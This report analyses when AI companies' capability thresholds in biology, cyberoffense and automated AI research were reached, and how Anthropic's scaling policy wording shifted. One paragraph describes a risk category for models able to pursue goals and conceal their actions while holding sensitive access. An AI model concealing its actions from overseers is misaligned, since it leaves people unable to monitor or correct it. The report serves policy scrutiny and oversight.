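Mythos 5.2 came closer to the threshold by some measures. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new.

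Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's decision. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the earlier Mythos 5.1 decision, noted how much Anthropic depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. With a new model every five weeks, Anthropic can't run all of these evaluations each time. It ran none with human participants for Opus 5 because it didn't expect that model to be stronger than Mythos 5.

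### Thresholds that changed

Anthropic's higher biology threshold has had at least three versions. The first, added on 31 March 2025, covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A later version covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current one is about replacing world-leading specialists and came with version 3.3 of the company's policy, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only one way a model could be dangerous, by substituting for scarce experts.

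Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5. The company judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone applying the previous wording, about help for expert-backed teams, might well have declared the threshold crossed in June.

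Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26* counts three updates to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in the 90 days after version 3.0 of 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that by August the company had changed its thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons.

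Companies can also change what they must do once they declare a threshold reached. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3 for Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. The amendment left the biology threshold unchanged but slightly reduced the security Anthropic had to provide after declaring it reached.

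### The dispute over AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers models that could replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically accelerate their work. In its 2026 system cards, it checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and whether the model is close to substituting for its research staff. It has answered no to both questions for every model up to Mythos 5.2.

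Mowshowitz disputes the latest decision, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But Anthropic's criterion counts only the acceleration caused by AI, which METR's figures put at about 1.7 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 times to meet the threshold, and 2.25 is well within METR's range. The decision depends heavily on a guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused, and a reasonable person could put the crossing in October 2026 or some months later.

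METR had also found an earlier decision poorly supported. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So even the claim that a model hasn't reached a threshold may only become convincing months later. Such claims have probably become harder to support since then, because Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research are now too easy (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

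General capability cannot predict when models will reach Anthropic's other autonomy category, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The category applies when people rely heavily on a system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal its actions. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 and some earlier models met these conditions. The first two depend partly on how people use a model, so a company could meet them by giving an existing model more access.

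### The order if only demonstrated ability counts

If precautionary declarations count, biology came first, and cyberoffense followed 7 months later at OpenAI and 11 months later at Anthropic. The order looks different if a threshold counts as reached only once the company is confident that a model has the ability.

| Threshold | Treated as reached | Company confident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower biology threshold | May 2025 | Between April and September 2026 |
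| OpenAI, High in biology | July 2025 | Not by February 2026 |
| Anthropic, cyberoffense (no formal threshold) | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | September 2026 |

The range for Anthropic's biology threshold reflects changes in the company's wording. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes CB-1 as "likely crossed" in April 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", a firmer statement than it had made in July. Three weeks later, it went back to only treating a model, Opus 5.5, as having them, although the two models' biology test results differed only modestly. The firmer wording is therefore weak evidence that anything had changed.

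The cyberoffense dates rest on clearer results. Mythos Preview had written working exploits for real software by April 2026. In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold, which implied that it had passed High too. In biology, OpenAI was still only "treating" its models as High when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

On this reading, cyberoffense reached its threshold no later than biology did. Anthropic's gap shrinks from 11 months to between zero and five, with cyberoffense first. If the biology threshold also required evidence that novices do better in a laboratory, it might have no crossing date yet, since the one large trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. Automated AI research comes last either way, unless METR's higher estimates are right.

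Persuasion could have been the first threshold declared reached. Small open models wrote messages as persuasive as human ones in early 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's first declaration in biology, so a company with a threshold at that level would have declared it reached then. OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a category at the time. The published experiments don't show that any model has reached a threshold for lasting influence or for changing an election result.
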